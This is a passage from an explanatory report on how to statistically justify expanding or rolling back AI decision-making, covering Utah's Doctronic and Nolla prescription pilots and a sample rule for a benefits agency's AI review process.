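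The state is sensible to wait, because the 91% applies only to the requests that the AI currently approves. Suppose the company loosened the rules so that the AI approved half of the requests it now escalates, and the new rules picked these no better than chance. The AI would then approve 140 more renewals per 1,000 requests, and physicians would have wanted to see about 97 of them. Good tuning should do much better, but the company would need a new sample to find out.

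### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The American College of Physicians wrote that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

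The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every refill. They promised to keep random sampling in the third phase and invited the board to join them in examining the agreement rates.

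The reply is a fair defence of the first phase, but the board was mostly worried about what comes later. In the second phase, a physician who spots a bad renewal can only try to reach the patient afterwards. The slow harm the board described would also be hard to detect from agreement rates, which measure each decision on the day it is made. The state's main safeguard here is a limit on how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

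Since then, the office and the board have formed a joint working group, and the state has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the pilot. In July, physicians still reviewed every refill, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the office could decide whether to extend it.

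The new rule for groups of medicines could slow the move considerably. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If each class is a group, reaching 250 prescriptions in every group would take at least 2,250 in total. By September, the AI had completed fewer than 600 requests itself. If only those count, at most two groups could have reached 250.

### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose reviewers find no serious error in a group's first 250 prescriptions. By the zero-defect formula given earlier, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. A service that renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month at that rate would make 120 serious errors a month. If reviewers catch only 80% of serious errors, the upper limit rises to 1.5%.

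The formula also assumes that the 250 cases are independent. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the 250 prescriptions came from 125 patients, and a mistake about a patient's history affected everything that patient received, the bound would be closer to 2.4%. The original rule was better on this point because it counted patients.

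Even with these bounds, the first phase can show that an AI is not obviously dangerous, because reviewers would almost certainly find a serious error among 250 renewals if 5% contained one. That is a reasonable condition for moving to a second phase in which physicians still review everything. If the next 1,000 cases also contain no serious errors, the bound falls to about 0.24%.

Nolla's first stage requires zero serious adverse events among 100 patients, which leaves an upper bound of 3.0% on the rate of these events. The stage can be as short as four weeks, and some side effects may take longer than that to appear.

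### Evidence from one case type does not carry over

The bound of 1.2% applies to the mix of cases that reviewers saw. Suppose 200 of the first 250 renewals were for blood-pressure drugs and five were for blood thinners. If reviewers found no serious errors in either group, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% for the blood-pressure drugs and 45% for the blood thinners.

In the invented caseload, the low-risk stratum has a defect rate of 1% and the high-risk stratum 12%. An agency that tested the AI on low-risk claims and then used it on high-risk ones would underestimate the defect rate by a factor of 12. On high-risk claims, the AI may misread documents it rarely sees, caseworkers may be worse at catching those mistakes, and each mistake may do more harm.

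This approach can make expansion very slow. Blood thinners and blood-pressure drugs go through the same software, identity checks and interview, so a good record with one should be some evidence about the other. A hierarchical model can use this kind of evidence to supplement the results for a group with few cases. For the blood thinners, it could give a bound far below 45%, but only by assuming that they resemble the other medicines, which is what the agency needs to find out.

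A good record on one type of case is better used as a reason to begin testing the AI on the next. Utah does roughly this with Nolla, whose AI writes first prescriptions instead of renewals. Two physicians must independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. Nolla's 95% pass mark is lower than Legion's even though its task is harder, perhaps because physicians have more room to disagree about which acne cream to start with than about whether to continue a drug.

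Approvals for AI can expand faster than the evidence supporting them. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warns that she has seen organisations accept one use of AI and soon end up with far more of it than they had planned. Within a year of signing its first agreement on renewals, Utah had authorised an AI to make first prescriptions, and at one point it had about 40 proposals for new pilots. Pavelle hopes to add drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe, but evidence about blood-pressure tablets won't be enough to show whether it can handle those drugs.

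### A rule for expanding and going back

Suppose the benefits agency wants caseworkers to spend less time on low-risk claims that the AI scores at 98% confidence or more, about 2,400 a month. It could write the following rule before it looks at any results:

- Reviewers decide random claims from this group blind, 100 a month, and compare their answers with the AI's original recommendations. The AI passes when its score on the sequential test reaches 80, provided that it has made no severe error.
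- Caseworkers then try the lighter review on a random tenth of the group. The final decisions have to pass the same test before the agency extends the lighter review to the rest.
- The agency tests every other group separately, and a pass in this one doesn't count towards a pass elsewhere.
- The group returns to full review if reviewers confirm a severe defect, if a monthly sample of 100 contains four or more defects, or if the supplier changes the AI.

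At the first step, an AI that is wrong on 0.5% of these claims would need about 535 reviews on average, or more than five months, to reach a score of 80. An AI that is wrong on 1% may not reach it for years. An agency that would accept a 1% error rate should therefore choose a limit higher than 2%, and it must do so before the test starts.

The agency also has to write down what counts as severe, because the hospital study showed that reviewers agree poorly on severity. "An award wrongly stopped for more than a month" is easier to apply than "serious harm".

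Testing many groups also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance, as with the confidence bands earlier. The agency can allow for this by requiring a higher score from each group, though this requires more reviews.

The agency should require less evidence to return to full review than it did to expand the AI's role, because a needless return wastes some staff time, while a missed fault leaves claimants with wrong decisions. At a true defect rate of 1%, the limit of four defects in 100 would cause a false alarm about once in 54 months. If the rate rose to 5%, the chance of an alarm in the first month would be 74%, and at 8% it would be 96%.

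Under Utah's rules for Nolla, a critical system failure or severe adverse event automatically pauses the AI's independent prescribing and restores physician review of every case, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The Doctronic agreement gives the state a broader power to end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it doesn't specify an error rate that would trigger this. A rule triggered only by severe events will also miss errors that nobody reports, so the monthly sample needs its own error limit.

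The agency can return to full review only if it has enough people to do it. At 400 claims a month each, it takes six caseworkers to fully review 2,400 claims a month. If the agency moves all six to other work as soon as the AI passes, then after an alarm it would have to either let claims pile up or leave a known fault in place. It should keep enough trained staff available to return for at least as long as it takes to collect a few hundred reviews under the new arrangement.
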